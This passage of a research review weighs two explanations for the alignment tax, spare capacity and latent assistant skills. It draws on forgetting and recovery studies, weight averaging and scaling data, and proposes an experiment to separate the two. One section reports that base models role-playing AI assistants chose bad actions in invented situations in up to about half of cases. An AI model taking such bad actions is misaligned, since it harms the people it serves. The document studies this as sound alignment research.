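The common shift is the average change over all old facts of the same kind. Suppose, for a person from Boston, the model gives Boston a score of 5, Chicago 2 and Denver 1, and only Denver is on the second list. If training adds 5 to every city on it, Denver scores highest, with 6. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the model has kept what it learned about this person, and subtracting the shift restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

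They trace the spontaneous recovery to normalization, a step that rescales the model's internal state to a fixed size. As the common part of that state grows, the part that encodes an individual fact has to shrink. This shrinking helps at first, because the model's initial guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the common part interferes, and further training reduces that part.

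Palit and colleagues then tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on facts it could already recall. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When they used real products, whose type helps predict the manufacturer, recall did not recover on its own. The common shift remained useful for predicting manufacturers, so training did not remove it.

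Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it undid some of the training. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new facts. The edit therefore worked better than going back to an earlier point in training would have.

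Assistant training may be more like the experiment with real products, because its examples share a tone and format that remain useful throughout. If so, part of the alignment tax could be a lasting shift that hides intact abilities. However, Palit and colleagues did not test alignment training and studied only one pretrained language model.

### Fast suppression, slow decay

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* examines how long a suppressed ability lasts. Its main experiment uses an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top of a tree expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on through four levels of rules, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has several possible expansions (six in the main version) that work like synonyms.

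The researchers pretrained a model with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three, so the model had no new rules to learn.

The model soon stopped using the deleted rules, whose share of its output fell from about half to nearly zero. The time this took was roughly proportional to 3^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the rule's level counted from the bottom, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

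The model could still interpret the deleted rules. When the researchers replaced part of a sequence with a deleted synonym, the model's internal state hardly changed, and it still predicted the next token almost as well as possible. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

Prompting the model did not bring back the deleted rules. Given the first half of a sequence that contained them, it wrote the second half almost entirely with the rules it had kept. If prompting fails to recover an ability, that is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

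Retraining on the full grammar gave a clearer result. If retraining began before the internal representations had decayed, the model recovered the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. If it began after they had decayed, the model recovered only the top-level rules faster. These relearning times come from a single run and are an imperfect measure of what survived. Relearning slowed even while the representations were intact, because continued training had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and that took longer to reverse.

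In the same work, researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters on passages that mixed English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, or about 0.1% of its pretraining. When the researchers resumed bilingual training from that point, its French returned almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English, relearning French took almost as long as it did for a model trained only on English. The researchers also retrained public code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single formatting style, but saw a similar gap between fast and slow forgetting only in limited cases.

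The slow decay also complicates the recovery test, because it occurred in the artificial grammar even though the model had no new content to store. The researchers attribute it to random differences between training batches, which gradually push the weights away from their pretrained values. A penalty that kept the weights close to those values delayed or prevented the decay without stopping the fast change in behaviour. So the permanent loss of an ability does not necessarily mean that the model ran out of room.

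### Averaging the weights

In 2023, Lin and colleagues reduced the alignment tax by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after,

where α is between 0 and 1. The "before" model had already learned to follow instructions, so they measured only the tax of the later stage. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than nearly all the other methods they compared, which included early stopping and LoRA. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when they replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as there was alignment data.

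Recovering abilities by averaging is ambiguous evidence that they survived training. Averaging puts some of the old weights back into the model, so the recovered ability may come from the saved copy and not from anything the trained model had kept. At α = 0, which restores the model from before RLHF, every ability returns but all the alignment gained is lost. At intermediate values, the reward fell too. If the loss of ability grows with the square of the weight change and the improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to the change, an equal average keeps half of the improvement and only a quarter of the loss.

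When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lower layers, both the reward and the old abilities improved, which is harder to explain as a partial undoing of the alignment training. They suggest that the two kinds of task rely on similar features in those layers, and that averaging gives the model a more varied set of them.

Averaging can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether an ability survived. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of several 7-billion-parameter models with those of their earlier versions and found no reliable benefit. One averaged model often repeated words and typically gave no final answer. They suspect the two sets of weights were too far apart.

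*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and adds a small network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's internal state before it predicts the next token. With this network, specialized models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5% of their specialized performance. Such a small correction suggests that much of the general ability was still present. But the method learns its corrections from general questions and their answers, so it may also have taught the models something new. The 93.4% is also not the share of lost ability that can be recovered, because that share depends on how much the models had lost before the repair.

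### Losses and gains on individual questions

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others ends up with the same score. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared models question by question. They counted a loss when an answer changed from right to wrong and a gain when it changed from wrong to right, then subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. For a test with *k* options, the expected share of losses from guessing is

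(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1),

where *a* and *b* are the accuracies before and after training. With four options and accuracies of 80% and 70%, this is 2% of the questions.

They compared the Qwen2.5 base models with the assistants that the developers had made from them:

| Parameters | Questions lost | Questions gained | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.5% | 10.5% | 17% |
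| 7 billion | 8.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| 14 billion | 8.0% | 8.9% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9% |

The last column divides the losses by the share of questions that the base model could answer without guessing, estimated from its accuracy. On this measure, the smallest model lost almost twice as much as the largest. In the Coder versions of the same models, the loss fell from 27% in the smallest to 12% in the largest. This is some evidence, from training that turned base models into assistants, that larger models keep more of their abilities even above a few billion parameters.

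The models were not matched for level of alignment, and their developers may have trained the smaller and larger ones differently. The trend also varied by subject. From the smallest model to the largest, losses fell from 10.9% to 4.6% of questions on logic but rose from 6.8% to 15.3% in a group of general knowledge tests.

Harmon and colleagues saw a similar trend after lightly training the Qwen2.5 assistants on reasoning examples. The model with 7 billion parameters lost 7.7%, the one with 14 billion lost 5.3%, and the one with 32 billion lost 3.9%. Riemer and colleagues had found the opposite trend in the same family with short writing tasks, so the effect of size seems to depend on the new task or the training settings.

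Some of these losses may be noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time both before and after training, it will appear to have lost the answer in 21% of comparisons. The correction assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, so it does not fully account for this. If larger models answer more consistently, they would appear to forget less.

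Other losses occurred because the prompt did not bring out an ability the model still had. With a chat-style prompt, the Coder base models seemed to have forgotten a lot, partly because they buried their answers in code. With worked examples in the prompt, the losses were much smaller. Many of the gains from assistant training probably also come from bringing out existing abilities better, as the few-shot results of Bai and colleagues suggested.

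Harmon and colleagues measured losses at several model sizes, but not how much of each loss could be recovered. The recovery experiments by Zheng, Palit, Tang and their colleagues did not compare a range of model sizes. Together, these studies cannot show whether small models permanently lose more abilities or just have more trouble using them.

### What recovery implies for the two explanations

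Recovery is good evidence against the simplest version of the spare-capacity explanation, in which new content replaces old content in a full model. If facts about new people had replaced facts about the old ones in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, practising half of the old questions could not have restored the answers to the other half. But that model may have had plenty of spare capacity, so the result does not rule out replacement in models as full as the smallest ones in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

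Other kinds of spare capacity could still matter. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found is a form of interference, since learning about some people disrupted answers about others. A larger model might keep the two groups more separate, which would make the shift smaller. Its alignment tax would then be lower because of its size, even if every ability were recoverable in both the larger and smaller models.

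Recovering old abilities also does not show that the *new* behaviour was latent. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model learned facts about 20,000 invented people, which it could not have known beforehand, and 96% of the old answers were still recoverable afterwards. A model with spare capacity should behave this way. Old abilities could survive under either explanation, so researchers have to test the base model before post-training to find out whether assistant behaviour was latent.

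## What experiment would separate the explanations?

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models of different widths either to act as assistants or to learn an arbitrary mapping, such as a random table that pairs words with codes, which no model could have learned in pretraining. If wide models lose less because they have spare capacity, they should lose less from both kinds of training. If they lose less because assistant behaviour is already present in them, they should lose less only from the assistant training. The experiment would also have to vary the pretraining text, because a wider model learns more from the same text. Researchers have already run parts of this experiment, but on models of a single size.

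### Why identical data are not enough

The obvious experiment is to pretrain models of several widths on the same text, give them the same post-training and compare how much each one loses. Doubling a model's width without adding layers roughly quadruples its parameters, so three models, each twice as wide as the last, might have 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Training each on 20 billion tokens would give 200, 50 and 12.5 tokens per parameter.

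If models of different widths are trained on the same amount of text, the widest has the most spare capacity. It has also learned the most, because larger models predict text better after the same amount of training. If it loses the least from alignment training, the result fits both explanations.

Giving every model the same number of tokens per parameter would remove the difference in fullness. But the widest model would then read 16 times as much text as the narrowest and have even more of an advantage in knowledge. Another option is to stop each model's pretraining at the same error. A common formula shows why a wide model then needs less text:

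pretraining error = A / N^α + B / T^β + E

*N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of tokens, and researchers fit the other values to real training runs. A larger *N* makes the first term smaller, so the model reaches the same error with fewer tokens. The table shows tokens read, with tokens per parameter in brackets. The token counts for the two larger models in the last row are invented.

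| Comparison | 100 million parameters | 400 million | 1.6 billion | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | 20 billion (200) | 20 billion (50) | 20 billion (12.5) | Fullness and knowledge |
| Same tokens per parameter | 20 billion (200) | 80 billion (200) | 320 billion (200) | Knowledge |
| Same pretraining error | 20 billion (200) | 5 billion (12.5) | 2.5 billion (1.6) | Fullness |

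The wide models' advantage probably came from fullness if it disappears at equal tokens per parameter, and from knowledge if it disappears at equal pretraining error. If it remains in both comparisons, the cause could be width itself, or knowledge in the first comparison and fullness in the second. More comparisons of this kind would not help, because a model's width and the amount of text it is trained on together determine both its fullness and its pretraining error. Researchers need a way to change a model's knowledge without changing its fullness.

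### Four things to vary

They could do this by changing the *kind* of text. The experiment would use three versions of the pretraining text, all the same length: one without assistant-like text, one with the usual amount and one with extra. Other text would replace whatever the researchers removed. Assistant-like text includes answers to questions, patient explanations and conversations in which one person helps another.

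The experiment would use 18 base models, one for each combination of three widths, two levels of fullness (12.5 and 200 tokens per parameter) and three versions of the text. One copy of each model would learn assistant behaviour, and a separate copy would learn the arbitrary mapping.

Even 200 tokens per parameter may not use up a model's capacity. According to Marek and colleagues, developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The experiment could include an extra version of the narrowest model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.7 trillion tokens, but the widest model would need 27 trillion tokens at the same ratio. Much smaller models would be easier to train to capacity, but they might be too weak to act as assistants.

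Researchers could also fill a model with useless facts, such as biographies of 2 million invented people, each with 50 bits of random detail. That is 100 million bits, or 1 bit per parameter in the narrowest model, about as much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored when each fact appeared 100 times. Repeating each 60-token biography 100 times would add 12 billion training tokens. The biographies would fill much of the model's capacity without adding any assistant skills.

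### A task that no model could already know

The arbitrary mapping might pair 10,000 words with codes, each drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities. Each pair carries 10 bits, so the table contains 100,000 bits, the most that 100,000 preference labels can carry. The researchers would draw the codes after pretraining, so no model could have learned the table during pretraining.

A model can only memorize a random table, whereas an assistant has to handle requests it has never seen. A rule such as "begin every answer about food with one made-up word and every answer about travel with another" would apply to new requests, but the model would need to recognize topics, which larger models may do better. The more closely the mapping resembles assistant behaviour, the more it draws on skills the model already has. It would therefore be sensible to test both a table and a rule. If width lowers the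 alignment tax of both by a similar proportion, the choice between them matters little.

The explanations then make these predictions:

| Change | Spare capacity predicts | Latent skill predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model learns assistant behaviour | Lower tax | Lower tax |
| Wider model learns the mapping | Lower tax | No change |
| More tokens per parameter, same width | Higher tax on both tasks | Lower tax on assistant behaviour, no change on the mapping |
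| Assistant-like text removed | No change | Higher tax on assistant behaviour, and less advantage for wide models |
| Assistant-like text added | No change | Lower tax on assistant behaviour, even in narrow models |

The early comparisons of large and small models tested only the first prediction, on which the two explanations agree. The explanations disagree most about fullness, predicting changes in opposite directions.

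### An invented result

Suppose the tax of learning assistant behaviour falls from 8 points in the narrowest model to 2 in the widest, while the tax of learning the mapping falls from 8 to 5. Width helps with both tasks, but more with assistant behaviour.

The mapping tax falls to 5/8 of its original size, and the assistant tax falls to 1/4. Since 1/4 = 5/8 × 2/5, we can treat 5/8 as the effect of width on any new task and 2/5 as the extra effect on assistant behaviour. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

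share due to capacity = ln(8/5) / ln(8/2) = 0.47 / 1.39 ≈ 34%

Capacity would account for about a third of the proportional fall, and latent skill for the rest. Subtraction would put capacity's share at half, because the mapping tax fell by 3 points and the assistant tax by 6. Proportions are better if the causes multiply, as curvature and responsiveness do in the simplified formula for the tax. But if the widest model *gains* from post-training, as the largest models did on some tests in 2022, its tax is negative and has no logarithm, so one has to subtract.

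The result is also sensitive to small errors. Capacity's share would be 50% if the widest model's mapping tax were 4 instead of 5, and 21% if it were 6.

The most important assumption is that the two tasks are equally difficult at every width. The researchers can make the taxes equal in the narrowest model by changing the table's length, but the taxes may not stay comparable in the widest. If wide models memorize tables more easily, the mapping tax will fall for a reason that doesn't apply to assistant behaviour, and the calculation will overstate the effect of capacity. One check is to measure the excess description length, the information a model needs to learn a task, at each width. It should stay about the same for the rule. The number of training steps would be a better measure for a random table, which has nothing that generalizes.

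The calculation also counts every general benefit of width as capacity, including the smaller relative weight changes of lazy training. The true share due to spare capacity could therefore be lower than a third.

The models pretrained without assistant-like text provide a second estimate. If the calculation is right, their assistant tax should fall by about as much as the mapping tax, to around 5/8 of its value in the narrowest model. If it still falls to a quarter, either the mapping was a poor comparison or the models learned the relevant skills from other text.

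### Controls

Researchers should train every model to the same level of behaviour, such as handling 80 of 100 test requests well or recalling 80% of the table. They could save copies of each model throughout post-training and estimate the tax when it reaches that level. Some narrow models may never reach it, as happened with Canale's smallest ones. Leaving them out would make narrow models look better than they are, so the researchers should report how many failed.

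The learning rate needs tuning at each width. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, pretrained models of many shapes and set the rate at

learning rate = 5 / (width × √depth).

For 12-layer models, this gives about 0.0028 at a width of 512 and 0.0005 at 3,072. In short trials with four very different shapes, the best rates differed widely but were nearly the same after this correction. Post-training may need another rule, so trying several rates at each width would be safer. Of the rates that reach the target, the researchers should keep the one with the lowest tax, because the rate that is best for the new task alone can cause much more forgetting.

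Running every condition with and without replay would help separate interference from a real shortage of capacity, because strong replay can prevent only interference. Recovery tests would show whether any lost abilities were still in the model. The experiment should also record weight changes, corrected for width, to show whether wider models needed smaller updates.

The experiment needs several random seeds because one point can change the result so much. Three seeds would require 54 base models in total. Canale recommends choosing the targets, tests and analysis before seeing any results. Canale also notes that most comparisons of alignment across model sizes have used only two to five sizes.

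Canale also proves that if the effort alignment requires is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates how fast that effort grows in large ones. For example, 10·√*N* + *N* grows like *N* to the power of 0.55 near *N* = 1, but like *N* to the power of 0.95 near *N* = 10,000. The alignment tax might behave the same way, so a result for models with up to 1.6 billion parameters might not hold for much larger ones.

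### Changing the text at a fixed size

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different text. They trained the first on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, just over 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to keep the length the same. They trained the third and fourth on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

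The researchers then asked each base model to act as an AI assistant and choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. They gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Bad actions, base model | Bad actions in situations unlike the added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
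| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI systems chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These models had the same size and nearly the same number of tokens per parameter, so the differences did not come from capacity. Researchers can therefore change how close a base model starts to the desired behaviour, as the proposed experiment requires. But text about AI differs from assistant-like text. Removing the text about AI made the model choose better, and the remaining text presumably still contained many good answers to questions.

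After post-training, the models whose pretraining text included descriptions of good AI systems scored 2 to 4 points lower on average over seven general tests than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues describe this as a small "safety tax", but the comparison measures the effect of changing the pretraining text, not the alignment tax of post-training. The difference could also be partly chance, because there was only one training run for each version of the text. The models are public, so other researchers could measure the tax of post-training by comparing each assistant with its own base model.

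They found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. The larger experiment could therefore use less compute, because researchers could branch a version with extra assistant-like text from an existing model. To remove such text, they would still have to start training again from the beginning.

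A well-funded group could afford even the full experiment. Each of these training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. Computation grows with parameters times tokens, so pretraining all 54 of the smaller base models would take roughly 27,500 H100 hours at the same efficiency, not counting the extra models trained to saturation.

### A tax that depended on the text

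Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came closer to measuring a tax. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, then trained others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 5% to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice.

To make the models less toxic, the researchers used steering, which leaves the weights alone and pushes a model's internal state in a direction linked to toxicity. They measured the tax as the rise in prediction error on ordinary web text. At three strengths of steering, they scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on two tests, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Matching the models on toxicity gives these comparisons:

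| Test | Clean model: toxicity reached | Clean model: tax | Model with 10% toxic text: toxicity reached | Model with 10% toxic text: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxigen | 19.8 | 0.28 | 16.3 | 0.03 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 20.4 | 0.12 | 20.1 | 0.03 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 13.3 | 0.28 | 14.3 | 0.23 |

On Toxigen, the alignment tax was about a tenth as large for the model trained on data that included toxic text, even though that model was more toxic before steering. Its advantage was smaller on the other test, and nearly vanished when steering brought toxicity to the lowest levels.

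Li and colleagues also tried preference training, which, unlike steering, can cause forgetting. It raised the prediction error of both models by 0.11. Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts fell from 46.1 to 13.0 in the model trained with 10% toxic text, but only from 31.2 to 29.7 in the clean model. This supports the latent-skill explanation, since the models had the same width but different training data. The model trained with toxic text had also seen slightly more text in total, so it should have had slightly less spare capacity and would have lost more from preference training if capacity were what mattered.

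The useful text here was bad examples. Similarly, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on extra stories of bad AI behaviour ended up better behaved after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that can recognize it. An experiment that removes assistant-like text should therefore treat good and bad examples separately.

Li and colleagues suggest that a concept interferes less with others when a model has been trained on more text about it. They tested this in a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in a layer of width 4. For each pattern, they measured the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped more with the rest, and the overlap fell as the group became more common.

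The width of a layer limits how low the overlap can go. With *n* patterns and a width of *d*, the largest cosine between any two directions is at least

√[(n − d) / ((n − 1) · d)].

For 12 patterns, this is 0.43 at a width of 4 and 0.21 at a width of 8. Width sets the amount of room, and the training text influences which concepts get it. If large models work the same way, extra assistant-like text should lower the alignment tax most in narrow models, where room is scarce. The proposed experiment could test this because it varies both width and text.

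### Assistants trained from old text

A model trained on no text about AI assistants would be another useful test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931, with 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. According to the release notes for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its developers turned it into an assistant by training it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and then used preference training with another language model as the judge.

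They also released a comparison base model with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Researchers could give both base models identical post-training and compare what each loses at the same level of behaviour. Because the two models have equal capacity, capacity would not explain a difference in the alignment tax.

Such a difference would still be hard to interpret, because the two kinds of text differ in far more than their mentions of AI. Old books also contain many clear explanations, so assistant behaviour could be partly latent in the older model too. Replay would also be harder, because the training data were not public when *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) described the release. Text generated by the model itself could be used instead.

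The 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues provides some evidence on this point. They trained their models before ChatGPT appeared, so the pretraining text could have contained few examples of modern AI assistants. If the largest models already had assistant skills, they must have learned them mostly from text by and about people.

### Open models that could serve

Two public series of base models could support a smaller version of the experiment without new pretraining. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and released 154 saved copies of each. Width and depth usually change together in this series, but two pairs of models differ only in width. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion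 parameters both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096.

The saved copies allow a comparison of the two models at the same fullness, measured in training tokens per parameter. The 1.4-billion-parameter model finished with 214 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model in its pair reached that ratio after about 88 billion tokens. However, a copy saved mid-run may not be equivalent to a finished model if the learning rate was still high at that point.

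*Gemstones* largely avoids this problem, because McLeish and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. They trained 22 models, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and many combinations of width and depth, on 350 billion tokens each. The best pair for this purpose is two 27-layer models with widths of 256 and 2,048. By the end of training, the narrow model had been trained on about 7,000 tokens per parameter and the wide one on about 175. A copy of the narrow model saved after 8 billion tokens would have roughly the same share of its capacity in use as the finished wide model.

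Parameter counts are a little misleading here because about half of the narrow model's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens into internal numbers and back, compared with about a tenth of the wide model's. Another pair, with 12 layers and widths of 512 and 3,072, is less suitable because training the wider model was unstable and the researchers had to use gentler settings for it.

Even the larger *Gemstones* models score only 28–33% on MMLU, little better than guessing, so alignment training could barely lower their scores. Prediction error on the pretraining text would be a better measure of how much ability they lose.

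Neither series varies the amount of assistant-like text. Biderman and colleagues showed that changing the text late in training can work. They repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the models' gender bias on the targeted test. But the original pretraining collection has since gone offline over copyright, so it is harder to repeat this approach with assistant-like text.

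A first test could train the 27-layer *Gemstones* pair and the 24-layer Pythia pair on both assistant demonstrations and a random table. If the wider model in each pair lost less of its existing ability than the narrower one when trained on the demonstrations, but not when trained on the table, skills already present would be a better explanation than spare capacity, at least for models of this size.
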